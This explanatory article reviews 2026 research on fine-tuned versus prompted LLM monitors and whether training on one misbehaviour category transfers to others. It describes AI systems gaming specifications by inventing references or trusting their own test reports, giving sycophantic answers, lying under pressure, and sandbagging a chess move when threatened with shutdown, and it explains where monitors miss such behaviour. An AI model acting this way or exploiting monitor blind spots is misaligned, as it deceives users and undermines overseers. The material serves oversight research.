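# Do LLM monitors fine-tuned on one kind of misbehaviour detect other kinds?

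## What a fine-tuned monitor is and what counts as negative transfer

An LLM monitor is a large language model that reads what another AI system wrote or did and judges whether that system misbehaved. Developers run monitors on conversations and on the logs of AI agents. For example, a coding agent may end a program early so that its tests never run, or an assistant may drop a correct answer because the user hinted at a wrong one. Developers can improve a monitor by fine-tuning it on labelled examples, which usually come from a few known kinds of misbehaviour. This training might also make the monitor better at catching other kinds, make it worse, or have no effect. Studies published in 2026 disagree about which happens.

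The monitor's input is a transcript, which contains the task and then the system's answer or, for an agent, the record of its reasoning and actions. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), by Yang, Hu and colleagues, is a test set of 3,010 such transcripts. Its basic prompt gives the monitor the role of a safety auditor, shows it the task and the response, and asks for a true-or-false verdict. A longer prompt also asks for the type of misbehaviour, its severity and exact quotations as evidence. Other monitors produce a number. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) ask the model to answer 1 if the transcript meets a written description of bad behaviour and 0 if it does not. The suspicion score is the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0. They also use a slower mode, in which the model reasons in text before giving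 a score from 0 to 100.

A prompted monitor is a model given only instructions. It needs no labelled data, and anyone can adapt it to a new kind of misbehaviour by rewriting the prompt. A fine-tuned monitor starts from the same sort of model, but its developers train it on examples labelled misbehaviour or benign, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine how it processes text). Many guard models, which sit beside a deployed assistant and classify conversations as safe or unsafe, are fine-tuned monitors. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, build theirs with a classifier head, an extra output layer that turns the model's internal state into a probability that the conversation is unsafe. Some developers combine the two approaches by fine-tuning on many classification tasks, each with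 its own prompt.

The effect on other categories matters because the misbehaviour that is easy to collect is seldom what a developer fears most. Insecure code is easy to produce in bulk. Specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of a task but not its intent, is much harder to gather because, as Yang and colleagues point out, nobody can easily predict which loopholes a model will find. Feng and colleagues argue that some failures will always surprise the people who assembled the training data. Narrow training that merely fails to help with such failures wastes some computing time, but if it makes the monitor worse at detecting them, tests on the familiar categories will still show only an improvement.

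### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning begins with labelled transcripts, some of which are easy to produce. Martin and Roger had a language model write 53,333 short conversations about computer security, some harmful and some harmless, and kept 46,623 after a stronger model graded them. Other transcripts are hard to label correctly. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies told by language models, and about a quarter of their labels changed when a GPT-5 judge with access to the true answers reviewed them.

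Each transcript then goes into a prompt that ends with a request for a verdict, such as 1 for misbehaviour or 0 for none. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The goal of training is to lower the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. If the transcript shows misbehaviour and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If the probability is 0.6, the loss is 0.51. An optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of transcripts (64 in Martin and Roger's runs), then moves on to the next batch.

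Martin and Roger compute the loss only on the answer, and Hopkins and colleagues compute it only on the final token. This single-token classification training gives the model one training signal per transcript and no indication of which passage made the transcript bad. Any feature that separates the two labels in the training set will lower the loss, even if it is unrelated to misbehaviour.

Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute, so Yang, Martin, Hopkins and their co-authors all use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the signal passing through each layer. LoRA freezes an original matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x,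 with a fixed constant scaling the added term. A W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting Martin and Roger chose, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

B starts as all zeros, so before the first training step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. Subtracting BA after training restores the original, which lets researchers compare the same model with and without the fine-tuning. The added matrices multiply every input that passes through the layer, so an adapter trained on insecure code is still active when the monitor reads a flattering answer to a medical question. Although the adapter is small, it can change the monitor's verdict on that answer.

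### Misses, false alarms and ranking

An invented example shows how the measures work. A monitor scores 200 transcripts, 100 with misbehaviour and 100 benign, using only five possible scores to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Suspicion score | Misbehaviour transcripts | Benign transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 40 |

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a transcript. At a threshold of 0.6, it flags 70 of the 100 misbehaviour transcripts and 10 of the 100 benign ones. Its miss rate, the share of misbehaviour transcripts it doesn't flag, is 30%. Its recall, the share it does flag, is 70%, which is always 100% minus the miss rate. Its false alarm rate, the share of benign transcripts it flags, is 10%; many papers call this the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduces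 the miss rate to 15% but raises the false alarm rate to 30%. Judging a monitor requires both rates, since one that flags every transcript has a miss rate of 0% and a false alarm rate of 100%.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random misbehaviour transcript scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. The example contains 10,000 such pairs. The misbehaviour transcript scores higher in 8,110 and ties in 1,110, so the AUROC is 0.87. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

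AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate the two groups regardless of the threshold. Hopkins and colleagues prefer it to accuracy because accuracy depends on a threshold, which may be a bad one if the model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low. Suppose further training lowered every score in the table by one step, from 0.9 to 0.7 and so on, with 0.1 becoming 0. At the old threshold of 0.6, the miss rate would double to 60% and the false alarm rate would drop to 1%, but the AUROC would still be 0.87.

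AUROC's weakness is that it includes performance at thresholds nobody would use. A monitor that reads millions of harmless conversations would be impractical if it flagged a tenth of them. Some researchers therefore fix a low false alarm rate and report recall at that rate. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 gives a 1% false alarm rate and 40% recall. Feng and colleagues also use a 1% rate, but they set the threshold on harmless conversations of the type the monitor was trained on, then apply it to unfamiliar failures. The 1% rate therefore holds for familiar harmless conversations, and false alarms could be far more common on unfamiliar ones.

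For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger report a related figure, logAUC. It is the area under the ROC curve between false alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%, with the false alarm rate on a logarithmic scale and the result rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The logarithmic scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. Random guessing would score about 0.02, so a logAUC of 0.5 is much better than chance.

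### Negative transfer needs a baseline

Transfer learning researchers study how to apply what a model learned from one body of data to another, and they have long known that doing so can reduce performance. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, call it negative transfer when data or knowledge from one domain reduces performance in the domain of interest. This definition doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the reduction. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, argue that comparing against the best possible model trained without the extra data would be misleading, because the difference might come from the algorithm rather than the data.

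Their own definition holds the algorithm fixed. Write A for the training procedure, S for the extra data, T for whatever data the target domain offers, and R for the expected loss on the target. The negative transfer gap is

R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

and negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive, that is, when the same procedure does worse with the extra data than without it. For a monitor, S is the labelled set from the category it trains on, and the target is a held-out category, one absent from that set. T is empty, since the monitor sees no examples of the held-out category before the test. The right comparison is therefore between the fine-tuned monitor and the same model, under the same prompt, without the fine-tuning.

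A capable language model can often recognise sycophancy or sabotage from a written instruction alone, so its baseline may be well above chance, and narrow training could make it worse. Wang and colleagues thought negative transfer unlikely when the target domain has no labelled data, but their reasoning does not apply to language models because it assumes a nearly random baseline that extra data could hardly make worse.

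A small fine-tuned monitor losing to a much larger prompted one is not evidence of negative transfer, because the two are different models. A steep drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar categories is not enough either. In the experiments of Hopkins and colleagues, fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training set, while AUROC on other types levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75. The detector was still barely ahead of the prompted baseline on those other types, so fine-tuning brought almost no gain there but did no harm.

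In one case, Martin and Roger found that training a monitor on harmful requests about computer security gave 75% of the improvement on dangerous agent actions that training directly on such actions would have given. Training can also make a monitor worse at detecting other misbehaviour. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, for instance, a small model trained on insecure code missed more specification gaming in coding tasks than it had before. All these monitors could score very well on the category they were trained on, so we can only tell whether training helped, hurt or made no difference on a held-out category by comparing the monitor's score there with the untrained model's.

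The definition leaves the researcher to choose the loss and the training procedure. In the invented example where every score drops by one step, training causes negative transfer if the loss is the miss rate, but not if it is one minus the AUROC. The training procedure also matters. Martin and Roger found that performance was highly sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and that the best learning rate differed between data mixes. A finding of negative transfer therefore applies to a particular model and training procedure, and may not hold for the same two categories of misbehaviour under a different setup.

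### What the test holds out

Studies of generalisation vary in how much their test data differs from their training data. A held-out example is a new transcript from a dataset that was also used for training, so its topics and formatting are familiar. A held-out source is a dataset that was not used for training, although it may contain a category of misbehaviour that the monitor was trained on, such as insecure code collected by another team. A held-out category is a kind of misbehaviour that was absent from the training data.

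Success at one level of generalisation is weak evidence of success at the next. *Latent Undertow* (2026) measured this for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. Under ordinary cross-validation, which holds out examples only, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.01. When each of 29 datasets was left out of training in turn and used as the test, the standard deviation rose to between 0.25 and 0.30, and the choice of dataset mattered more than the design of the probe. LLM monitors may well vary less than probes, but this difference is a reason to distrust any claim of generalisation that rests only on held-out examples.

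*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which studies classifiers of malicious prompts, separates the other two levels by running both leave-one-dataset-out tests and tests that leave out an entire category of attack. This separation is difficult because a new category usually comes in a new dataset, with its own formatting and typical length. A monitor that does badly on it may be failing because of the category or because of the dataset.

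The monitor studies fall at different points on this scale. Martin and Roger train on agent transcripts from two software environments and test on two others, using the same description of misbehaviour throughout. This is close to holding out a source. They also train on computer security requests and test on agent actions, which changes the category and the prompt as well. Hopkins and colleagues hold out half of their types of lie, but the misbehaviour in the test is still lying.

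Feng and colleagues exclude seven kinds of failure from training and use a language model as a judge to check the exclusion. The judge usually found the excluded property in under 1% of the training conversations it sampled, and most of those matches were false positives. However, the underlying models' pretraining data already contained many of these failures, so a category held out of fine-tuning is not necessarily new to the model. Feng and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a guard model learns which behaviours count as unsafe from the later safety training.

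## The view that training on one category harms detection of others

The main evidence that narrow training harms detection of other misbehaviour comes from Yang and colleagues, who first posted their results in January 2026. They fine-tuned small monitors on misbehaviour that is easy to collect, such as insecure code, and tested them on specification gaming, which was not in the training data. Their model missed 49% of the specification gaming in coding tasks before fine-tuning and 86% after training on insecure code. When trained on all the misbehaviour they had collected, it missed 70%.

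### A benchmark of matched pairs

AutoMonitor-Bench, the test set, contains 1,505 tasks, each with one response that shows misbehaviour and one that is benign, for 3,010 responses in total. A monitor can't score well by reacting to the topic, because every alarming request appears once with each kind of response.

| Category | Code | Question answering | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 976 | 196 | none | 1,172 |
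| Sycophancy and bias | none | 408 | 554 | 962 |
| Specification gaming | 298 | 578 | none | 876 |

Yang and colleagues rank the categories from explicit to implicit, with safety and permission violations at the explicit end because the harm is visible in the response itself. For the code portion, they reused synthetic data that Betley and colleagues published in 2025, which pairs a secure and an insecure program for the same task. In one pair, the insecure program turns off the step that neutralises user input before it reaches a web page, so an attacker could plant a script there. The question-answering portion comes from HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. Crowdworkers had compared two replies to the same harmful request, and Yang and colleagues used the preferred reply as the benign example and the rejected one as the misbehaviour. They also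 required the final reply to be at least ten tokens long, to remove trivial refusals.

The sycophancy and bias category covers cases where something in the request leads a model to wrongly answer a question it would otherwise have got right. The questions all have known answers and range from school arithmetic to graduate-level science, with a set of moral scenarios as well. The researchers gave each question a cue pointing to a wrong answer. They wrote ten cues of three types: an opinion from the user or a colleague, a block of metadata that lists that answer, and a fake security alert that leaks it. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 answered the questions with and without the cue. A case entered the benchmark only if the same model was right without the cue and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. In one transcript, the model reasons that D might be more accurate, then picks A because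 the metadata listed A.

The specification gaming examples took the most work to build. The tasks come from seven existing sources, including two sets of programming exercises, a digital forensics benchmark, workplace safety cases and a situational judgement test for UK doctors. The researchers rewrote each task to include a loophole or a bad incentive. Some requests offer a bonus for finishing today. Others mention that the system accepts the model's own report on whether its tests passed, or that an automated reviewer reads the author's notes and can be influenced by them. One request asks for a legal memo with three academic references, supplies no sources, and adds that the checker doesn't verify that references are real. The gaming response invents the references, while the benign one answers the legal question correctly from the statute. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 produced the responses.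 A response counted as gaming only if two reviewers agreed that it pursued apparent success while violating the intended task.

### Prompted models on the benchmark

Before training anything, Yang and colleagues ran 22 prompted models on the benchmark, 12 proprietary and 10 open-weight. They focused on models costing less than $10 per million output tokens because a monitor has to read a lot of text. GPT-5-Mini had the lowest miss rate, followed by Gemini-2.5-Flash. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen model in the comparison, had the highest, at about 0.7. The ranking by false alarms was very different. GPT-oss-120b raised the fewest, although it was among the worst for misses, and two Llama-3.1 models raised the most.

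Across the 22 models, those with lower miss rates tended to flag more benign responses (the correlation between miss rate and false alarm rate was −0.54). Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of an inherent tension between safety and usefulness, but the correlation is only moderate, and differences in one rate account for about 29% of the variation in the other. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had comparatively low rates of both, so models differ in how well they judge as well as in how readily they flag a response.

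The prompt also shifts the balance between misses and false alarms. The researchers compared the plain request for a verdict with a prompt that demands quoted evidence and one that includes a few labelled examples. Each cell in the table below gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate, over all categories.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict with evidence | Labelled examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
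| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17 / 0.41 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.22 / 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.15 / 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.58 | 0.11 / 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 / 0.39 | 0.20 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.29 |

For the first three models, every prompt change that lowered one rate raised the other. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering mostly moves a monitor along this trade-off. Qwen3-14B is an exception in their results, since asking it for evidence lowered both rates.

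Results also differed by category. Prompted models caught safety violations most easily, but requiring evidence produced many more false alarms there, perhaps because harmful requests contain plenty of alarming text to quote. The models missed a lot of sycophancy and seldom raised false alarms about it. The researchers suspect that sycophantic reasoning is spread through a response, so there is often no single passage for a monitor to cite.

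### Training on the categories that are easy to collect

Most of the open-weight models either missed a large share of the misbehaviour or flagged a large share of the benign responses. Fine-tuning is the obvious remedy, and Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether cheap data would be enough. They assembled 153,581 training examples in five subsets:

| Training subset | Examples |
|---|---|
| Safety violations, code | 23,023 |
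| Safety violations, questions | 19,504 |
| Sycophancy, questions | 40,140 |
| Sycophancy, reasoning tasks with traces | 56,204 |
| Sycophancy, reasoning tasks without traces | 14,710 |

A trace is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In the training set, 72% of the examples are of sycophancy and none are of specification gaming, so specification gaming is a held-out category. None of the training responses appear in the benchmark. The training set could be so large because, unlike the test set, it does not need a matching benign example for every misbehaviour example.

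The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 into six monitors, one for each of the five subsets and one for all five together. They used LoRA at rank 16, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, batches of 64 and a single pass through the data, which came to about 360 weight updates for the insecure-code monitor and 2,400 for the one trained on all the subsets. All six gave verdicts on misbehaviour in response to the same general audit prompt, which doesn't define the term. Martin and Roger instead write separate criteria for each task, and this difference may affect what a monitor learns.

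The next table gives the 4B model's results, again with the miss rate before the false alarm rate. Each row is a monitor and each column is a test set.

| Trained on | Safety: code | Safety: questions | Sycophancy: questions | Sycophancy: reasoning | Gaming: code | Gaming: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.17 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.05 | 0.62 / 0.06 | 0.49 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.11 |
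| Safety: code | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.57 / 0.02 | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.47 / 0.00 |
| Safety: questions | 0.51 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.63 / 0.02 | 0.70 / 0.04 | 0.60 / 0.11 | 0.29 / 0.03 |
| Sycophancy: questions | 0.21 / 0.67 | 0.02 / 0.93 | 0.05 / 0.66 | 0.02 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.89 | 0.01 / 0.64 |
| Sycophancy: reasoning, no traces | 0.61 / 0.31 | 0.19 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.41 / 0.27 | 0.28 / 0.14 |
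| Sycophancy: reasoning, with traces | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.15 / 0.82 | 0.14 / 0.52 | 0.11 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.79 | 0.08 / 0.69 |
| All five subsets | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.25 | 0.70 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.02 |

Training on insecure code cut the monitor's miss rate on insecure code from 0.59 to 0.00 and its false alarm rate from 0.29 to 0.03. But the trained monitor missed about 128 of the benchmark's 149 cases of gaming in code, compared with about 73 for the untrained model. Misses also rose in the other four columns, including harmful answers to questions, which the benchmark puts in the same broad category as insecure code. False alarms fell in every column, so training made the monitor generally more likely to return a benign verdict. A program that cheats by hard-coding the expected outputs may contain no security hole, so a monitor that has learned to look for security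 holes would probably miss it. Yang and colleagues describe the result as "strong distributional bias and negative transfer".

Training on sycophantic answers to questions instead made the model flag too many responses. Judged on misses alone, it is the best general monitor in the table, with a miss rate below 0.1 in every column except insecure code. But its false alarm rate ranges from 0.64 to 0.93. It flagged 89% of the honest programs in the gaming set and two thirds of the benign answers in the category it was trained on. A monitor like this is useless in practice because it would send most responses to a human for review.

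Training on all five subsets removed both extremes. That monitor did well on insecure code and reasonably well on sycophancy, with false alarm rates between 0.02 and 0.25. Its miss rate of 0.70 on gaming in code, against 0.49 for the untrained model, is the most worrying result in the study because the monitor worked well elsewhere. The much broader training set recovered less than half of the loss seen in the insecure-code result, so narrow training data does not seem to fully explain that loss. On gaming in question answering, the miss rate hardly moved, from 0.33 to 0.35, while false alarms dropped from 0.11 to 0.02, so the fine-tuned monitor was better on those tasks.

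### The same experiment on a model twice the size

A four-billion-parameter model's failures might simply reflect a lack of capacity. For the version published in July 2026, Yang and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen3-8B.

| Trained on | Safety: code | Safety: questions | Sycophancy: questions | Sycophancy: reasoning | Gaming: code | Gaming: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.148 / 0.395 | 0.167 / 0.398 | 0.596 / 0.049 | 0.528 / 0.083 | 0.433 / 0.466 | 0.372 / 0.128 |
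| Safety: code | 0.003 / 0.029 | 0.342 / 0.260 | 0.711 / 0.093 | 0.745 / 0.000 | 0.899 / 0.010 | 0.557 / 0.002 |
| Safety: questions | 0.358 / 0.247 | 0.153 / 0.138 | 0.725 / 0.000 | 0.597 / 0.043 | 0.443 / 0.191 | 0.351 / 0.019 |
| Sycophancy: questions | 0.056 / 0.763 | 0.041 / 0.628 | 0.157 / 0.181 | 0.108 / 0.451 | 0.152 / 0.790 | 0.120 / 0.211 |
| Sycophancy: reasoning, no traces | 0.605 / 0.147 | 0.230 / 0.413 | 0.676 / 0.005 | 0.641 / 0.005 | 0.586 / 0.221 | 0.458 / 0.076 |
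| Sycophancy: reasoning, with traces | 0.099 / 0.630 | 0.041 / 0.704 | 0.137 / 0.154 | 0.231 / 0.217 | 0.282 / 0.678 | 0.198 / 0.213 |
| All five subsets | 0.004 / 0.008 | 0.128 / 0.122 | 0.194 / 0.096 | 0.275 / 0.097 | 0.779 / 0.007 | 0.420 / 0.009 |

The larger insecure-code monitor behaved almost exactly like the 4B one. After training, it missed almost no insecure code but missed more in all five other categories than it had before, and its miss rate on gaming in code rose from 0.433 to 0.899. The larger model had less to gain from this training, because it already caught 85% of the insecure code with only a prompt, yet it ended up slightly worse on gaming than the 4B monitor.

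The 8B monitor trained on sycophancy without reasoning traces is an outlier because it failed in its own category. On sycophancy in reasoning tasks, its miss rate rose from 0.528 to 0.641, while its false alarm rate fell almost to zero. It also missed 0.605 of the insecure code, four times the base model's rate. At 4B, the same training data produced one of the best specialists in the study, with both rates at 0.04 on the same sycophancy test. The test set may explain part of the gap, because it combines responses with and without traces, but the 4B monitor handled the same mixture well. The 8B training run appears to have failed. A monitor that never learned its own category is weak evidence about how learning one category affects the others, so this result should carry little weight on either side of the argument.

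The monitor trained on all five subsets again did well wherever it had training examples, with miss rates from 0.004 to 0.275 and false alarm rates of about 0.12 or less. Its miss rate on gaming in code was 0.779, compared with 0.433 for the base model. It also raised almost no false alarms there, flagging about one of 149 honest programs, while the base model flagged about 69. Yang and colleagues conclude that the failure to generalise is not limited to the 4B model, and their tables support this for insecure code and for the full training set.

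### Labels from human preferences

Several design choices affect how far these numbers can be trusted. The question-answering part of the safety category relies on crowdworkers' preferences, which Yang and colleagues used because they supply many matched pairs. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that the crowdworkers only had to pick the more harmful of two replies. If both were harmful, the milder one was still recorded as the harmless choice.

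Chehbouni and colleagues sorted about 4,200 of these preferred conversations by hand. They found that 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused the request or explained what was wrong with it. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model failed to give a useful answer, for instance by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports a similar result for a cleaned version of the same collection, where the filter removed 903 pairs from the harmless portion as toxic and kept 1,284.

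If the audit's share held in the benchmark, a monitor with perfect judgement would have a false alarm rate of about 44% on safety questions. The untrained models had rates of 51% and 40%, so much of their apparent oversensitivity could come from the labels. The exact share is uncertain because the ten-token minimum will have removed some of the useless replies. Training on such labels could also do harm, since it rewards a monitor for accepting replies that are only less bad than an alternative it never sees. But this problem affects only 196 of the 3,010 test responses and about an eighth of the training data. The rise in missed gaming after training on insecure code does not depend on preference labels.

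### Gaming on cue

Every gaming case in the benchmark contains a planted temptation. Yang and colleagues defend this by arguing that when a model produces a poor result unprompted, nobody can reliably tell whether it was gaming the task or wasn't good enough. A planted loophole and a known correct answer make the label checkable. They accept that this makes the tasks less natural, and they present the benchmark as a complement to later work that would search real transcripts for gaming.

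The defence is reasonable, but it makes both error rates less informative about deployment. Benign responses in the gaming set appear alongside text about unchecked references or a reviewer that can be manipulated, which is rare in ordinary traffic, so the false alarm rates here are a poor guide to those of a deployed monitor. The miss rates may not carry over either, because a loophole written into the request is probably easier to notice than one that a model discovers in the middle of a long coding session. A monitor that misses the first kind would presumably miss the second, so the benchmark is, if anything, a lenient test.

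The cues cause a different problem in the sycophancy data. The data is constructed so that every sycophantic response ends on the answer the cue suggested, while every benign response ends on the correct answer, which is always different. A monitor can tell them apart by checking whether the final answer matches the cue, without following the reasoning. Success on the sycophancy columns may reflect this shortcut, and there is no reason to expect it to help detect programs written to game their tests.

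The gaming labels also depend on the judgement of two people. The paper's main text calls them domain experts, while the appendix describes them as PhD students with training in psychology and data science. They had reference answers, which matter more than credentials for a programming exercise. On questions about medical confidentiality or network forensics, their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct, and the paper does not report how often they disagreed.

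### Verdicts without scores

All the monitors answer true or false. Yang and colleagues chose this format to keep the labels unambiguous and the evaluation reproducible, and they add that monitoring in practice need not be binary. An earlier version of their paper listed the absence of confidence scores as a limitation. Without scores, readers cannot draw an ROC curve or compute an AUROC, and most cells in the two tables have more than one possible interpretation. For example, the 4B insecure-code monitor missed more gaming in code, but its false-alarm rate on the same tasks fell from 0.35 to 0.06. It may have become worse at telling gaming from honest work, or it may only have a higher threshold for raising an alarm. Recalculating the tables can partly distinguish between these explanations.

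In some cells both error rates moved in the same direction, so no recalculation is needed. Training the 8B model on insecure code made it worse at detecting sycophantic answers to questions. Out of 204 responses of each kind, misses rose from about 122 to 145 and false alarms from 10 to 19, and no choice of threshold turns that into an improvement. By contrast, monitors trained on harmful answers to questions did better on gaming in question answering at both sizes. At 4B, the miss rate fell from 0.33 to 0.29 and the false alarm rate from 0.11 to 0.03. At 8B, the miss rate fell from 0.372 to 0.351 and the false alarm rate from 0.128 to 0.019. The drops in misses are small enough to be chance, but the drops in false alarms are not. So the study that makes the best case for negative transfer also contains some positive transfer to the category it was designed to test. The study does not discuss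 these cells.

### One run of each monitor

Each monitor in the tables was trained only once, with the random seed set to 2026. The seed determines the starting values of LoRA's A matrix and the order of the examples. Yang and colleagues fixed it so that others could reproduce their results, but reproducing one run does not show whether a different seed would have led to the same conclusion.

A result from one fine-tuning run often would not repeat with a different random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares language models fine-tuned with five seeds on standard tasks. On one task, the standard deviation in accuracy was about four percentage points (a variance of 18.2). In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed of a LoRA run produced about twice as much variance as the sampling of test questions did. Performance on unfamiliar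 data can be even less stable. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compares 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model. Copies with similar scores on ordinary test data generalised very differently.

The central result is large enough to hold up despite there being only one run per model size. With 149 cases, sampling error on the untrained model's miss rate is about four percentage points. Even if differences between seeds added twice that variance, a rise of 37 points would be several standard deviations. The 8B model also serves as a rough second run, and its miss rate rose by 47 points. Smaller differences are less reliable. For example, the 4B monitor trained on sycophancy without traces slightly improved on the base model in both respects on gaming in code, but another seed could easily reverse that. It is also unclear whether the same data failed at 8B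 because of the model, the seed or the learning rate. Yang and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and report no search for a better one, although Martin and Roger found that tuning it was important.

The paper also does not give the proportions of misbehaviour and benign responses in the training subsets. Since the examples did not have to come in pairs, a subset could contain far more misbehaviour than benign responses, and a monitor trained on it would learn to flag by default. That could be why the 4B monitor trained on sycophantic answers flagged nearly everything, so its false alarms may have more to do with how the researchers assembled the subset than with sycophancy as a category.

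## The view that a stronger prompted model is the better general monitor

Fine-tuning did less damage in the lie-detection experiments that Hopkins and colleagues published in August 2026, but it helped little. A larger model that was only prompted separated its own lies from truths almost perfectly. If this holds for misbehaviour in general, a developer who wants a general monitor should put the effort into a more capable model and a good prompt. The experiments also avoid two weaknesses of the *AutoMonitor-Bench* training runs, because the data was half lies and half truths and the researchers could compute an AUROC.

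### Collecting lies

Hopkins and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that contradicts what the model believes. Because checking the model's belief is harder than checking that a statement is false, which is easy, they first asked each question neutrally and recorded the model's answer. They then asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play, and looked for a contradiction. They used a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" to test whether the model would stand by the false answer. Finally, a GPT-5 judge removed borderline cases.

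Some earlier detectors were trained on lies that the tested model did not produce. Hopkins and colleagues suspected that detectors trained on such lies learn the wrong features, so they built 12 settings in which models lie of their own accord or under pressure, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. In one setting, a model told that it is a strong chess player finds the move that leads to mate in two. When the prompt instead threatens permanent shutdown for playing above a rating of 1200, the model picks a worse move and confirms it when asked to reconsider. In another setting, the model learns from examples in the prompt that a star marks the correct option. The researchers then put the star on a wrong option, and the model chooses it and defends the choice with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star.

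Lying rates depended more on the setting than on model size. Every model lied in more than 76% of sandbagging cases, where a model underperforms on purpose or denies an ability it has. The rate stayed below about 32% in the sycophancy settings.

The researchers first labelled answers using simple signals, such as whether an answer moved towards the user's opinion after a hint. But a hint sometimes changes an answer at random, in either direction, and this rule counted even random changes towards the user as lies. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about 25% of them overall, and 46% in a setting that tests whether a model judges a message differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own.

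### What fine-tuning added

Hopkins and colleagues chose to fine-tune Google's Gemma-3 models because these models had room to improve. When only prompted, the 27B model had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half, with about 5,000 examples per split and up to five passes through the training data. The model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

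Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but only to 0.70–0.75 on held-out types, and further training did not close the gap. If the untrained model also averaged about 0.60 on the held-out types, training added 0.10 to 0.15, which is small but useful. The gain would be smaller compared with the best prompt for each type.

On either reading, training mostly failed to improve the detector. Hopkins and colleagues raise the possibility that it weakened the model's general ability to recognise lies, but the detector still did slightly better than its baseline on average, so there is no sign of general weakening. The average could still hide losses on particular types of lie, because transfer between types was very uneven.

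The prompted Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, far above any fine-tuned Gemma detector's score on unfamiliar lies. This is the strongest result in favour of prompting, but each model judged its own lies, so the transcripts differed and Gemma's lies may have been harder to recognise. A fairer test would give both monitors the same transcripts.

### Why third-person questions work better

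The wording of the prompt also mattered. Hopkins and colleagues compared four prompts on untrained models. In two, they asked the model that had written the answers, "Did you lie?" In the other two, they presented the conversation as a transcript of another assistant and asked for a rationale and a score from 1 to 100. The third-person prompts worked better at every model size, even though the plainer of the two left out the system messages, where much of the pressure to lie appears.

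The researchers suggest that a model challenged mid-conversation sometimes repeats its lie, and that a model playing a role tends to stay in character. Presenting the text as someone else's takes the model out of the role. To answer "Did you lie?", the model also has to report what caused its earlier answer, and a model that followed a star may have no access to that cause. A third-person monitor only has to find the evidence in the transcript.

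Part of the advantage may come from the answer format, however. The shorter "Did you lie?" prompt required a one-letter answer immediately, while both third-person prompts let the model reason first. The longer self-report prompt allowed reasoning but still ended in a letter, which usually ranks transcripts less finely than a score out of 100. The fine-tuned detectors also had to answer without reasoning, which may explain some of the gap between them and the best prompted models.

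When a developer asks about a transcript in the third person, the monitor doesn't have to be the model that wrote it, so the developer can use the strongest model available.

### Fine-tuned judges in 2024

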